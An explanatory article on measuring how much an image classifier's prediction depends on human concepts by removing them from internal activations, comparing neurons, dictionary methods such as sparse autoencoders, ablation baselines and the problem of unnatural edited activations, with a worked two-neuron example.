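# Attributing an image classifier's prediction to concepts by ablation, and how this differs from attributing it to neurons

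## How an image classifier reaches a label, and what neurons and concepts are in it

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label such as "zebra" based on a numerical score. Concept attribution by ablation measures how much of that score is due to something a person would recognise in the picture, such as stripes. An analyst finds the pattern of internal activity that represents stripes, removes it, runs the rest of the network as before, and takes the change in the zebra score as the contribution of stripes.

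The example comes from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), who asked in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* how sensitive a prediction of "zebra" is to the presence of stripes. Saliency maps, a common kind of explanation at the time, mark the pixels that most affect a score. Kim and colleagues imagined saliency maps for two cat pictures, with the ears brighter in one map, and doubted that anyone could tell from them how much ears matter for "cat". Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) made a more general complaint in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, that a heatmap shows where the important pixels are but not what they depict.

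An analyst could also remove single neurons instead of concepts. This is easier because a network's neurons are already separate, whereas someone has to find the concepts first. The two methods would be equivalent if each neuron stood for exactly one concept, but many neurons don't come close to that, although some do.

### From pixels to a label

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in the numbers from the layer before it, combines them, and passes on new numbers. To study one layer, an analyst cuts the network there and writes the whole classifier f as two functions, one after the other:

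f(x) = g(h(x))

Here x is the image, h is the part of the network up to and including the chosen layer, and g, the head, is everything after it. The output of h is a vector called the activation, a = h(x). The analyst chooses the layer, and the choice affects the results. In experiments by Fel and colleagues on ResNet50, a widely used classifier, concept extraction and estimates of concept importance were both better towards the end of the network.

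A neuron, or unit, is one coordinate of a. The fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, has 256 of them. In a convolutional network, "neuron" here means a channel. The network slides one filter across the image, which gives the neuron a map of values, one for each position. Kim and colleagues flatten all the maps into one long vector, while a method called ICE keeps the positions separate and can therefore locate a concept within the image. CRAFT, a related method, starts from activations that the network has already averaged over positions, so it loses the location.

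The head ends in one raw score per class, the logit. If the cut lies at the penultimate layer, the head is a single linear step, and the logit of a class is

y = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₚaₚ + b

where p is the number of neurons, w holds one weight per neuron for that class, and b is a constant. The softmax function then turns the logits of all classes into probabilities that add up to one. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum:

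P(class c) = exp(y_c) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)

With logits of 4 for "zebra", 2 for "horse" and 0 for "cow", the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The label is the class with the largest logit, which also has the largest probability. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so an ablation that lowers all three by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. An ablation that raises only the "horse" logit lowers the probability of "zebra", even though the "zebra" logit stays the same. The label can also stay the same when the logits and probabilities change considerably.

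Attribution means assigning shares of an output to the parts that went into it, such as pixels, neurons or concepts. One method is ablation, in which the analyst replaces a part's value with a baseline, such as zero, and runs the head unchanged. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe the test in causal terms, counting a part as responsible for a behaviour if replacing its activation shifts the prediction. TCAV, a score introduced by Kim and colleagues, uses a derivative instead. It gives the share of zebra images for which a tiny step in the direction of stripes would raise the zebra logit. This derivative measures sensitivity to a little more of the concept, which may differ from the effect of removing the concept entirely.

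### Why a neuron need not match a concept

There is evidence for treating neurons as concepts. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared each neuron's response map with a large set of images in which people had outlined objects, parts, textures and other things. In an AlexNet trained to classify places, it found neurons that match heads, castles, lamps and stairways, although the training labels named only scenes. When the neurons were gradually replaced with random mixtures of neurons, the number of recognisable concepts fell. It would not have fallen if the network had spread its concepts over the neurons in no particular way, so individual neurons do seem to be somewhat special directions.

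The match between a unit and its concept is loose, however. Bau and colleagues scored it by intersection over union, which is the area where the unit's response and the outlined concept overlap, divided by the total area they cover. A perfect match scores 1. The units they selected for display on the project's page score between 0.06 and 0.29. The scores may be low partly because the procedure counts only the strongest half per cent of a unit's responses, but even these selected units fall well short of detectors that respond to their concept and nothing else.

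Some neurons respond to several different things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the image classifier InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. Many neurons had a clear meaning, including a family of curve detectors in different orientations and a neuron for dog heads in any pose. But neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether it was detecting a shape common to all three, Olah and colleagues generated images that excite the neuron as strongly as possible. The images contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shared feature. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and a neuron with a single meaning is called monosemantic.

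One concept may also need many neurons. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) tested this in *Net2Vec* by running AlexNet on Broden, the image collection behind Network Dissection, which has over 60,000 images and labels for 1,197 concepts. For each concept, they built one detector from the single best filter in a layer and another from a weighted sum of all the layer's filters, with weights trained for that concept. Depending on the layer, the weighted sum did at least as well as the best filter for 76 to 92 per cent of concepts when the task was to outline the concept, and for 85 to 90 per cent when the task was to detect whether it was in the picture.

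Those percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because a single filter is just a weighted sum in which all weights but one are zero, so the sum should do better whenever there are enough images to train it. Consistent with this, of the 133 concepts that a single filter recognised better than the sum in AlexNet's fifth layer, 103 had at most 20 positive training images. The number of filters each concept needed is more informative. Fong and Vedaldi retrained the detectors on only the top few filters and watched where performance stopped improving. For outlining, performance peaked at 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For recognition, it levelled off by about 50 filters for most kinds of concept, and at around 15 for scenes. Removing one filter from a layer like this therefore removes only part of the concept.

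Fong and Vedaldi also counted how often concepts share a filter. About 15 per cent of the filters in AlexNet's first layer were each the best single filter for at least 20 concepts in the outlining task. Some sharing is unavoidable in that layer because there are more than ten concepts for every filter. In the fifth layer, they show a filter that responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. This is a less clear case of sharing, since one could call it a single concept, "torso of a farm animal", that has no everyday word. No similar concept covers everything neuron 4e:55 responds to.

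Comparing the number of neurons with the number of concepts also suggests why networks end up this way. A layer needs at least as many neurons as concepts to give each concept its own neuron, as *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) sets out formally. A layer of 256 neurons has far too few for the 1,197 concepts in Broden, let alone for everything that occurs in photographs. According to *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), the leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several neurons and letting the patterns overlap. This complicates ablation because, as Cirillo and colleagues point out, a polysemantic neuron mixes the causal pathways of all the concepts it takes part in, so intervening on the neuron intervenes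 on all of them.

Researchers disagree about how common clean neurons are. Olah and colleagues, who report spending thousands of hours on individual neurons, think that a neuron, or failing that some other direction in the layer, is typically understandable. *ESSI* (2026), a later study of a vision model, treats neurons with a clear meaning as lucky exceptions and calls hidden activations usually polysemantic. These positions are closer than they sound, because both allow for meaningful directions that are not neurons.

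### Concepts as directions

If a concept can be a pattern across many neurons, the natural way to write it down is as a vector v with one entry per neuron, a direction in the space of activations. A neuron is then the special case of a vector with a single non-zero entry. How strongly the concept is present in one particular image is a number, the coefficient u. With a dictionary of k concept vectors, the activation for an image becomes

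a = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₖvₖ + r

where r is the residual, whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce. The vectors stay the same for all images, while the coefficients and the residual change from one image to the next.

In this formula, the size of a coefficient means nothing by itself, since doubling v and halving u gives the same activation. An ablation can remove the product uv. The head receives the residual as well as the concepts, so if the residual is large, the named concepts may cover only a small part of the computation. The formula also assumes that concepts add linearly. This assumption is convenient and has a good deal of evidence behind it, but Fong and Vedaldi list it as a limitation of their method, and Fel and colleagues mention work that represents a concept by a subspace of several directions instead of a single vector.

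### Three ways of finding concept vectors

The most direct way to find a vector for a concept is to start from examples. For stripes, Kim and colleagues collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, run both through the network up to the chosen layer, and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier has a flat boundary in activation space. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to this boundary and points toward the striped side. The examples need not come from the network's training data, and in some experiments 30 images from a search engine were enough.

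This vector only has to separate the examples from the random images, so any set of images will yield one, even a random set. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and discard the concept unless its TCAV scores differ consistently from the 0.5 that a meaningless direction would give. The vector also picks up whatever tends to accompany the concept in the examples. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a vector for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because CEOs are often pictured in suits and ties. Vectors for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often point in similar directions. A linear classifier also yields only one concept at a time and isn't trained to reconstruct the activation, so it supplies a v but no full set of coefficients and no residual.

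A second family of methods finds recurring patterns in the activations and needs no examples of the concept. Fel and colleagues showed that the main methods of this kind solve the same problem under different constraints. The analyst takes n images, usually of one class, and stacks their activations as the rows of a matrix A. The method then finds a matrix V, whose columns are the concept vectors, and a matrix U, whose rows hold each image's coefficients, so that UVᵀ approximates A with as little error as possible.

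ACE uses k-means clustering, which assigns each activation exactly one concept, with a coefficient of 1. The concept vectors are the cluster centres, so every reconstruction lies close to activations that really occur, but an image of a zebra on grass has to count as either stripes or grass. Principal component analysis (PCA) only requires the concept vectors to be at right angles to one another, and it gives the smallest possible reconstruction error for a given number of vectors. However, its coefficients are nearly all non-zero and may be negative, so a reconstruction can contain negative values that the layer never produces. Because PCA finds directions of variation, it can also miss a pattern present in every image of the class, such as the dog's head in a set of dog images. ICE and CRAFT use non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which allows no negative numbers in U or V. Concepts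 can then only add to an activation and never cancel each other, which tends to produce vectors for parts of things. Standard NMF works only on layers whose activations are never negative, but variants exist for other layers.

Fel and colleagues measured the trade-off on three classifiers and ten classes of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. They reported the following for the penultimate layer of ResNet50:

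| Method | Reconstruction error (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

Sparsity here is best read as the share of coefficients equal to zero. The paper's text defines it as the share that are non-zero, but K-means assigns only one concept to each activation, so it could not score 0.95 under that definition. Instability measures how much the concept vectors change when the analyst extracts them again from another part of the data. PCA reconstructs the activations best but is the least stable, while K-means reconstructs them worst and is the most stable. NMF falls between them, with an error close to PCA's and stability closer to that of K-means, which is why Fel and colleagues chose it. The order was the same for the other two networks, EfficientNetV2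 and MobileNetV2.

That comparison dates from 2023 and leaves out the method that has since taken over much of the field, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations of the large one, which itself stays unchanged. Its encoder computes the coefficients and its decoder adds up the concept vectors:

u = ReLU(Ea + c)

â = u₁v₁ + … + uₖvₖ + d

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, E is a matrix of trained weights, and c and d are constant vectors. Training minimises

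‖a − â‖² + λ(|u₁| + … + |uₖ|)

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, and the right-hand term penalises using many concepts at once, with a strength λ that the researcher picks. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) describes how this penalty also shrinks weak features that should be present. The common alternative, the Top-k autoencoder, drops the penalty, keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero.

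The number of concepts k can be from two to more than a hundred times the number of neurons, according to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026). This makes the method appealing if superposition is real, because a dictionary no larger than the layer could not hold all the layer's concepts.

The entries have no names, so someone has to look at the images with the highest coefficients for each entry and decide what they have in common. With more than 100,000 entries, researchers usually have a language model do this. Because the images may have more than one thing in common, *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* instead adds the concept vector to the activation that a vision encoder computes for a blank white image, and has a language model describe what appears.

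An SAE limits how many coefficients are active, but this doesn't ensure that each dictionary entry matches a human concept. Cirillo and colleagues warn that the dictionary may not contain the concept an analyst is looking for. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, describe how "striped belly", an attribute of birds, can split into one entry for the stripe pattern and another for the belly region, neither of which matches the attribute by itself. They built pairs of synthetic images that differ in only one attribute, such as a solid or striped belly, and checked whether the entries they had matched to that attribute switched on and off accordingly. Larger dictionaries matched the human labels better on ordinary images but tended to do worse on these pairs. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues recommend dictionaries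 of moderate size.

Autoencoder entries with a single meaning seem harder to obtain from images than from text. For an autoencoder trained on both, *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) reports a score for single-meaning entries of 0.492 on images and 0.869 on text at layer 15. One suggested reason is that an image patch is an arbitrary cut from a continuous picture and often mixes object, background and texture.

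Stability is the other weak point. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained the same autoencoder several times on the same data, changing only the random starting values. They matched the concept vectors from different runs as closely as possible and measured stability as the average cosine similarity between matched vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. On DINOv2, a large vision model, a Top-k SAE reconstructed 89.5 per cent of the variance in the activations but scored only 0.54 on stability. They write that, as a first approximation, about half of the concepts reappear in a second run. Two variants of NMF scored around 0.93 on stability but reconstructed only 55 and 67 per cent of the variance. This is the same trade-off between reconstruction and stability that was found in 2023, now with SAEs at the reconstruction end.

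The proposed remedy is to require each concept vector to be close to a weighted average of real activations. The modified autoencoder reached 89.3 per cent and 0.93. Its dictionary also aligned better with the weights that the final layer uses for each class. This matters for attribution because removing a concept vector at right angles to all those weights from the penultimate layer would not change any logit, however clear the concept's meaning to a person. For ResNet50, with the largest dictionary tested, the average alignment was 0.31 for the ordinary autoencoder and 0.62 for the modified one.

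Every method in this family is limited because a dictionary counts as good if it reproduces the activations, and a concept can be prominent in the activations without the head using it. Fel and colleagues give the example of grass in a photograph of a St Bernard. "Grass" may be needed to describe the activation but have little to do with the label. Extraction finds candidate concepts, and a separate step is needed to determine which of them affect the label.

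### A toy layer with two neurons

A layer small enough for mental arithmetic makes these definitions concrete. Let the penultimate layer have two neurons, and let the dictionary hold two concepts:

stripes: v₁ = (2, 1)

grass: v₂ = (1, 2)

An image of a zebra in a meadow has the coefficients u = (3, 1), that is, a lot of stripes and some grass. Its activation is

a = 3 × (2, 1) + 1 × (1, 2) = (7, 5)

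with no residual. Both neurons are polysemantic, since each responds to stripes and to grass, and both concepts extend over both neurons. Of the 7 in neuron 1, stripes supply 6 and grass 1. Of the 5 in neuron 2, stripes supply 3 and grass 2. Somebody who saw only the numbers 7 and 5 could not tell this. With the two vectors in hand it is a matter of solving two equations, which have exactly one solution, because the vectors point in different directions. They do not point in very different directions: their cosine similarity is 0.8.

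A concept's coefficient depends on which other concepts are in the dictionary. Suppose an analyst has found stripes but missed grass. The best fit to (7, 5) with stripes alone has a coefficient of 3.8 and leaves a residual of (−0.6, 1.2). The stripe coefficient has risen from 3 to 3.8, although the image and the network are unchanged, because the stripe vector now accounts for some of the grass. Now suppose the analyst has both vectors and adds a third, (1, 1). There are then more concepts than neurons, as in superposition, and the solution is no longer unique. The coefficients (3, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 3) both reproduce the activation exactly, and both use two active concepts, so counting active concepts doesn't distinguish them. The penalty in the SAE formula is lower for (3, 1, 0), whose coefficients add up to 4 rather than 5, but this depends on the lengths chosen for the vectors.

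With the original two concepts, let the head weigh the neurons by w = (1, −0.5) for the class "zebra", with no added constant. The zebra logit is

y = 1 × 7 − 0.5 × 5 = 4.5

Neuron 1 therefore counts in favour of "zebra" and neuron 2 counts against it. Stripes, which people would consider the better evidence for a zebra, increase the activation of both neurons.

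## What it means to remove a concept from a network

An analyst can remove a neuron by overwriting one number, but removing a concept requires separating its share of each neuron's activation from the shares of other concepts. In the toy layer, removing stripes means subtracting the 6 that stripes supply to neuron 1 and leaving the 1 that comes from grass. Researchers use three main procedures, which can give different contributions for the same concept in the same image.

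### Subtraction, rebuilding and projection

The most direct procedure subtracts the concept's share from the activation:

a′ = a − uᵢvᵢ

The other concepts and the residual stay in place, and the removed concept's contribution is g(a) − g(a′), the logit before removal minus the logit after. For the zebra in the meadow, subtracting stripes leaves (7, 5) − 3 × (2, 1) = (1, 2), the activation of a meadow without a zebra. The logit is then 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, so stripes contribute 4.5, the entire zebra logit. Grass contributes nothing because its positive effect through neuron 1 and its negative effect through neuron 2 cancel.

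An analyst can also rebuild the activation from the remaining concepts alone, as Fel and colleagues do. This drops the residual along with the concept:

a′ = Σⱼ uⱼvⱼ, summed over every j except i

The analyst has to compare the result with the full reconstruction â = Σⱼ uⱼvⱼ, which also lacks the residual. Comparing it with the original activation would count the effect of losing the residual as part of the concept's contribution. With both concepts in the dictionary, the toy layer has no residual, and rebuilding gives the same 4.5 as subtraction. If the dictionary lacks grass, the stripe coefficient is 3.8 and the reconstruction is (7.6, 3.8), with a logit of 5.7. Removing stripes leaves (0, 0) and a logit of 0. The contribution of stripes is therefore 5.7 against the reconstruction but 4.5 against the original activation, because the residual itself contributes −1.2. The 4.5 matches the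 earlier answer only because grass contributes nothing here. Real residuals can be large. Fel and colleagues report an error of 0.57 for NMF on ResNet50, which means that the discarded part is more than half as long as the activation.

With a linear head, subtraction and rebuilding agree because the residual cancels out of both comparisons. The concept's contribution is its coefficient times the dot product of the class weights and the concept vector, here 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. With a head of several layers, the two methods can differ because they remove the concept from different starting points. Subtraction starts from the activation the network computed, but the residual may still contain traces of the concept that the dictionary missed. Rebuilding leaves out the residual, which removes those traces but means studying a simplified activation. With NMF, rebuilding also keeps every neuron at or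 above zero because it adds up non-negative concepts, whereas subtraction can push a neuron below zero if the dictionary overstates the concept's share.

Projection needs no dictionary, only the vector of the concept to be removed:

a′ = a − (a·v / ‖v‖²) v

Here a·v is the dot product and ‖v‖² is the squared length of v. The resulting activation has no component along v, the concept's direction. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) uses this formula to remove concepts from sentence representations. For sparse autoencoders, the paper removes the whole subspace spanned by the most active entries, because one concept may be split across several of them.

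For stripes in the toy layer, a·v is 7 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 19 and ‖v‖² is 5, so projection removes 3.8 times the stripe vector. This leaves (−0.6, 1.2) and a logit of −1.2, for a contribution of 5.7. But the image contained only 3 units of stripes, and the other 0.8 comes from grass, as it did when the dictionary lacked grass. Projection therefore removes part of the grass too. The dot product of the activation with the grass vector is 1.8 after projection, while subtraction leaves it at 5, its value for the grass in this image by itself. Neuron 1 also ends up at −0.6, which a layer that finishes with a ReLU cannot produce.

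*PaCE* (2024), a paper on language models, gives the example of an activation that means "red apple". Projecting out "red" also disturbs "apple" if the two directions overlap. Decomposing the activation into "red" and "apple" and then removing the "red" component leaves "apple" intact. The method therefore collects as many concept vectors as possible before it removes anything.

A large dictionary can also make the decomposition non-unique, as *PaCE* points out. This happened in the toy layer with the third vector (1, 1). Subtracting stripes has an effect of 4.5 under the solution (3, 1, 0) and 3.0 under (2, 0, 3), although the image, the network and the stripe vector are the same. Projection gives 5.7 in either case. It is more reproducible because it ignores the other concepts in the dictionary, which is also why it damages them.

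It may be impossible to remove a concept without changing the others. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) defines erasure as setting one concept's strength to zero while keeping every other strength the same. Strength here is the cosine similarity between the activation and the concept vector. In the toy layer, no activation meets this definition. The original has a cosine of 0.88 with grass, while any activation at right angles to stripes has a cosine of 0.6 or −0.6. If strength means the coefficient instead, subtraction meets the definition exactly, with stripes at 0 and grass still at 1. A layer with hundreds of neurons has more directions at right angles to stripes, so some activation may meet the cosine definition, but Canizales and colleagues acknowledge that practical procedures may change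 the other concepts too. They compare three such procedures on three classifiers. Their own procedure searches for the activation most similar to the original that is at right angles to all the erased vectors, which amounts to projecting out several concepts at once.

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) measures this side effect. For any other meaningful direction f, the collateral change is f·(a′ − a), and the damage is the average of its square over many such directions. The aim is to find the edit that reaches the intended alignment with the target with the least damage. By this measure, even subtraction has a side effect in the toy layer, because the stripes it removes were partly aligned with grass.

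Removing one concept from an image classifier can also suppress others. P-ClArC corrects classifiers that rely on an artefact in the training images, such as a timestamp, by subtracting activity along the artefact's concept vector each time the network runs. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) tested this method on artificial artefacts. With an ordinary concept activation vector, the classifier became slightly more accurate on images with the artefact but considerably less accurate on clean images, because the edit also suppressed concepts entangled with the artefact. With vectors adjusted to be at right angles to one another, the corrected classifier did well on both kinds of image.

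*Reactive Model Correction* (2024) examined a classifier of skin lesions. The classifier's vector for light reflections also gave high values for pale skin and white patches of skin, and the vectors for the artefacts were not at right angles to the directions for the diagnoses. The paper proposes suppressing an artefact only under certain conditions, such as when it is present in the image. This protects clean images, but it doesn't protect the other concepts in an image where the artefact is suppressed. An analyst measuring how much reflections contributed to the prediction for one image would still get a number that includes some of the contribution of pale skin.

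### What takes the concept's place

The calculations so far set the coefficient to zero, but an analyst can choose any baseline b:

a′ = a − (uᵢ − b)vᵢ

With a linear head, the contribution is then (uᵢ − b) times the dot product of the class weights and vᵢ. Cirillo and colleagues list three common choices for ablation in general: zero, the average over a dataset, and the value from another input. For the stripes in the toy image, they give:

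| Baseline for stripes | Activation afterwards | Zebra logit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (1, 2) | 0 | 4.5 |
| Dataset mean, if it is 1 | (3, 3) | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Another zebra with a coefficient of 4 | (9, 6) | 6.0 | −1.5 |

Each of these is a legitimate choice, because the resulting contributions measure different things. Setting the coefficient to zero measures how much of the logit depends on there being any stripes at all. This makes sense if a coefficient of zero means that the concept is absent, as it roughly does for NMF and for autoencoders with non-negative coefficients. It makes less sense for PCA, where coefficients can take either sign. Some analysts also subtract the average activation before fitting the dictionary, in which case setting all the coefficients to zero gives the average activation rather than an activation of zero.

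Replacing the stripe coefficient with its mean measures how much the logit depends on this image having more stripes than average, so the result depends on the dataset. If the mean is 1 over a varied collection of photographs, stripes contribute 3.0. If it is 3 over a collection of zebras, stripes contribute zero, even though they supply the entire logit. Mean ablation within one class can therefore hide the concept that defines the class.

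Replacing a value with one from another image gives a contrast between two particular pictures, and the contribution can be negative, as in the table. Cirillo and colleagues made this kind of swap in an image classifier that they had retrained to recognise sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. They took the output of one module while the network processed a vacuum cleaner sound and inserted it while the network processed rain. With the swap in the first block, the logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and the label changed to "vacuum cleaner". The module's output was therefore enough to produce that label, but the swap replaced everything the module had computed rather than a single concept.

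Averaging swaps over many images removes the dependence on one arbitrary partner image. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) trains a network so that chosen neurons line up with named concepts, then shuffles one concept's values among the test images and divides the new error by the old. A ratio near 1 means the concept made little or no difference. The ratio for "airplane" was near 1 for bedrooms and much higher for airfields.

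A baseline can also be evidence for one of the classes. In *LCE*, Kong, Gong and Wang (2024) covered regions of a breast ultrasound image in various combinations and calculated each region's average effect on a ResNet50's diagnosis. The usual way to cover a region is to paint it black. But benign tumours in ultrasound images look much like black blocks, and the network classified an entirely black image as benign with a probability of 96 per cent.

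With such a network, painting part of a malignant tumour black removes evidence for "malignant" and adds evidence for "benign", so the region can seem more important than it is. In an image of a benign tumour, the region can seem less important than it is, because the black patch replaces some of the evidence it covers. Kong and colleagues switched to random pixels with the same mean and variance as the dataset. This noise does not resemble a tumour, but a scanner would not produce it either.

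Setting activations to zero has the same problem, though it is harder to see. If an analyst sets an entire penultimate layer to zero, each class's logit equals its constant b, and the network still predicts the class with the largest constant. Zero activations are therefore not neutral between the classes, even though they contain no image information.

### One position, the whole image or the pixels

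In a convolutional layer, the analyst must also choose the positions at which to remove the concept. Local removal edits one position, and global removal edits all of them. If an image shows a zebra and a striped deckchair, local removal could show which object's stripes mattered, and global removal would give their joint contribution.

In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) compared the two with each other and with removal in the pixels. The classifier was ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, trained further to distinguish 70 aircraft families with 92.2 per cent accuracy. Its last convolutional stage has 768 neurons at each of the 49 positions in a 7 × 7 grid. Sharma trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 entries on these activations. It reproduced 99.8 per cent of their variance, leaving a very small residual. He then hand-picked eight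 entries that looked interpretable, including ones for landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each entry, he took the 50 test patches where its coefficient was highest.

Sharma removed a concept by rebuilding the activation without it. He encoded the activation, set the concept's coefficient to zero, decoded the result and ran the rest of the network, then compared the output with that from the full reconstruction. As a control, he removed a random dictionary entry instead. To remove the concept from the pixels, he blurred either the patch in question or the 3 × 3 block of patches around it, and as a control he blurred a random region of the same image. The table gives the average drop in the correct class's logit and the share of images whose predicted label changed.

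| Removal | Logit drop | Logit drop, random control | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry, at its strongest position | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Entry, at all 49 positions | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Blur of one patch | 0.478 | 0.080 | 1.5% |
| Blur of a 3 × 3 block | 4.503 | 1.074 | 22.0% |

The largest effect of removing any single entry was 0.237, about half the average effect of blurring one patch. That entry responds to wings and engines, and its 50 strongest patches all came from Boeing 747s.

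Local removal has a smaller effect than global removal largely because of the network's design. After this stage, the network averages the activations over the 49 positions, so an edit at one position reaches the classifier at 1/49 of its size. Global removal had about fourteen times the effect of local removal, as expected if the entries were active over much of the grid. The local result is therefore weak evidence about whether landing gear matters for the label.

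The comparison with blurring is also uneven, because a blur removes everything in the region, including whatever the other 8,191 entries represent there, and a 3 × 3 block covers nearly a fifth of the image. Blurring also changes activations outside the region, since each position in a late layer depends on a wide area of the image. Blurring only the target patch lowered the entry's coefficient there by 0.31 on average, compared with 1.58 for the 3 × 3 block. The network seems to use much of the surrounding area to compute "landing gear" at one position.

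The random control for the autoencoder is weak because most entries of a sparse dictionary are inactive on any given image, and zeroing an inactive entry changes nothing. A random entry that was active on the same image would have been a harder test. Sharma concludes that the entries point to regions that matter for the prediction but are not individually decisive, because the evidence is distributed over many entries and positions. He notes that removing one entry at a time may underestimate the broader concept. The study shows that an entry can be easy to recognise and still have almost no effect when it is removed alone, but it covers only eight chosen entries in a single autoencoder, so it can't show how common this is. The result supports the case in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) for testing visual features with controlled interventions.

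Generative models can now remove an object from an image more cleanly than blurring, which is crude. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for naming neurons, used such a model to erase the object that a neuron's name refers to and fill in the rest of the scene. In a ResNet50 that classifies places, erasing a volcano brought the activation of the "volcano" neuron close to zero, and erasing a steam train did the same for the neuron named after it. This checks the neuron's name but not its contribution to a label, because the experiment measured the neuron's activation rather than a class score. The generative model also sometimes leaves the object in the picture or adds artefacts elsewhere. If the activation then stays high, it is unclear whether the name is wrong or the edit was bad.

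Editing a concept out of the pixels, even perfectly, measures something different from removing it from the activations. If someone paints out a zebra's stripes and runs the network again, every concept that depended on the stripes changes, perhaps including "zebra-like texture" and "savannah animal", and the result is the combined effect on the label. If an analyst instead removes the stripes concept from a late layer, those other concepts keep their original values. The result is then only the stripes concept's direct effect on the head's output, which will often be smaller.

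Removing stripes from the pixels is therefore the better test of how the network responds to real stripes. Removal in the activations is more useful for locating the concept inside the network, but it relies on the vector actually representing stripes. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) offers a partial check on this by producing pictures of what changes when an autoencoder's entries are altered. In models applied to photographs of birds and cars, altering different entries produced distinct visual changes, and the entries corresponded to different parts of the image.

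### Activations that real images don't produce

The main objection to removing a concept from the activations is that the edited activation may be one that no image would produce. The head was trained on activations from real images, and that training did not determine how it should respond to others. An analyst might therefore mistake the head's response to an unrealistic activation for the contribution of stripes.

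In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that unnatural activations are hard to avoid. If a class's activations fill a disc of radius r in a layer of two neurons, combining neuron 1's value at the disc's right-hand edge with neuron 2's value at the top gives a point about 1.41r from the centre. This point is outside the disc, although both values came from real images of the class. Their proof covers every shape except a box with sides parallel to the neuron axes. A baseline from another image therefore doesn't guarantee a natural activation when removing either neurons or concepts. They also found that three common methods produced activations in language models that were clearly different from natural ones. One of these methods was reconstruction with a sparse autoencoder, with nothing removed. Comparing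 an ablation with a reconstruction doesn't solve the problem if the reconstruction is itself unnatural.

Such a departure can be harmless. If the head ignores a direction, an activation can move along it by any amount without changing the output. In the toy layer, a hundred units of grass would be unlike anything in the data but wouldn't change the zebra logit. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a departure is harmless depends on the claim being made. An analyst who used the same edit to make a claim about the "meadow" logit could be badly wrong.

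Harmful cases arise when an edit turns on a part of the network that stays off for real images, which Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. We can show this in the toy layer by giving its head another neuron, which computes ReLU(a₂ − 2a₁) and adds the result to the zebra logit. For any natural mixture of stripes and grass, a₂ − 2a₁ equals −3 times the stripe coefficient, so the neuron stays off and doesn't affect the prediction. Subtracting stripes gives (1, 2), which keeps it off, but projecting stripes out gives (−0.6, 1.2), which turns it on with a value of 2.4. The neuron then raises the logit from −1.2 to 1.2, so the apparent contribution of stripes falls from 5.7 to 3.3.

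An analyst may also miss the change because it doesn't show up in the images tested. In another small example, Grant and colleagues construct an edit that produces the intended class in some contexts and an unrelated class in others. Finding all such cases would require testing every context, which they consider infeasible.

The simplest fix is to move the edited activation back to where natural activations lie. Setting the negative value in (−0.6, 1.2) to zero gives (0, 1.2), which a ReLU layer could produce, but the additional neuron is still on, and the activation again has a component along the stripe vector. Moving the edited activation to the nearest natural mixture instead gives (0.36, 0.72). This turns the neuron off but leaves only grass, at about a third of its original strength, although the edit was meant to leave grass unchanged.

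Nobody knows the exact region of natural activations in a real layer, so analysts approximate it with weighted averages of observed activations. These averages may not be natural either. In Grant and colleagues' example, a shift towards class A changes the decision only through a hidden pathway, a neuron that is off for all the natural activations. When they move the edited activation to the nearest average of class A activations, that neuron turns off and the decision no longer changes. But this average is also unnatural. It lies halfway between the two natural activations of class A, and its score under their formula is zero, so the network would not assign it to class A.

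A dictionary whose reconstructions stay close to real activations also helps. Fel and colleagues measured the distance from reconstructions to the nearest real activation. For EfficientNetV2, it was 2.44 with PCA, 1.98 with NMF and 1.76 with k-means. K-means comes closest, but it allows only one concept per activation, so removing that concept leaves nothing.

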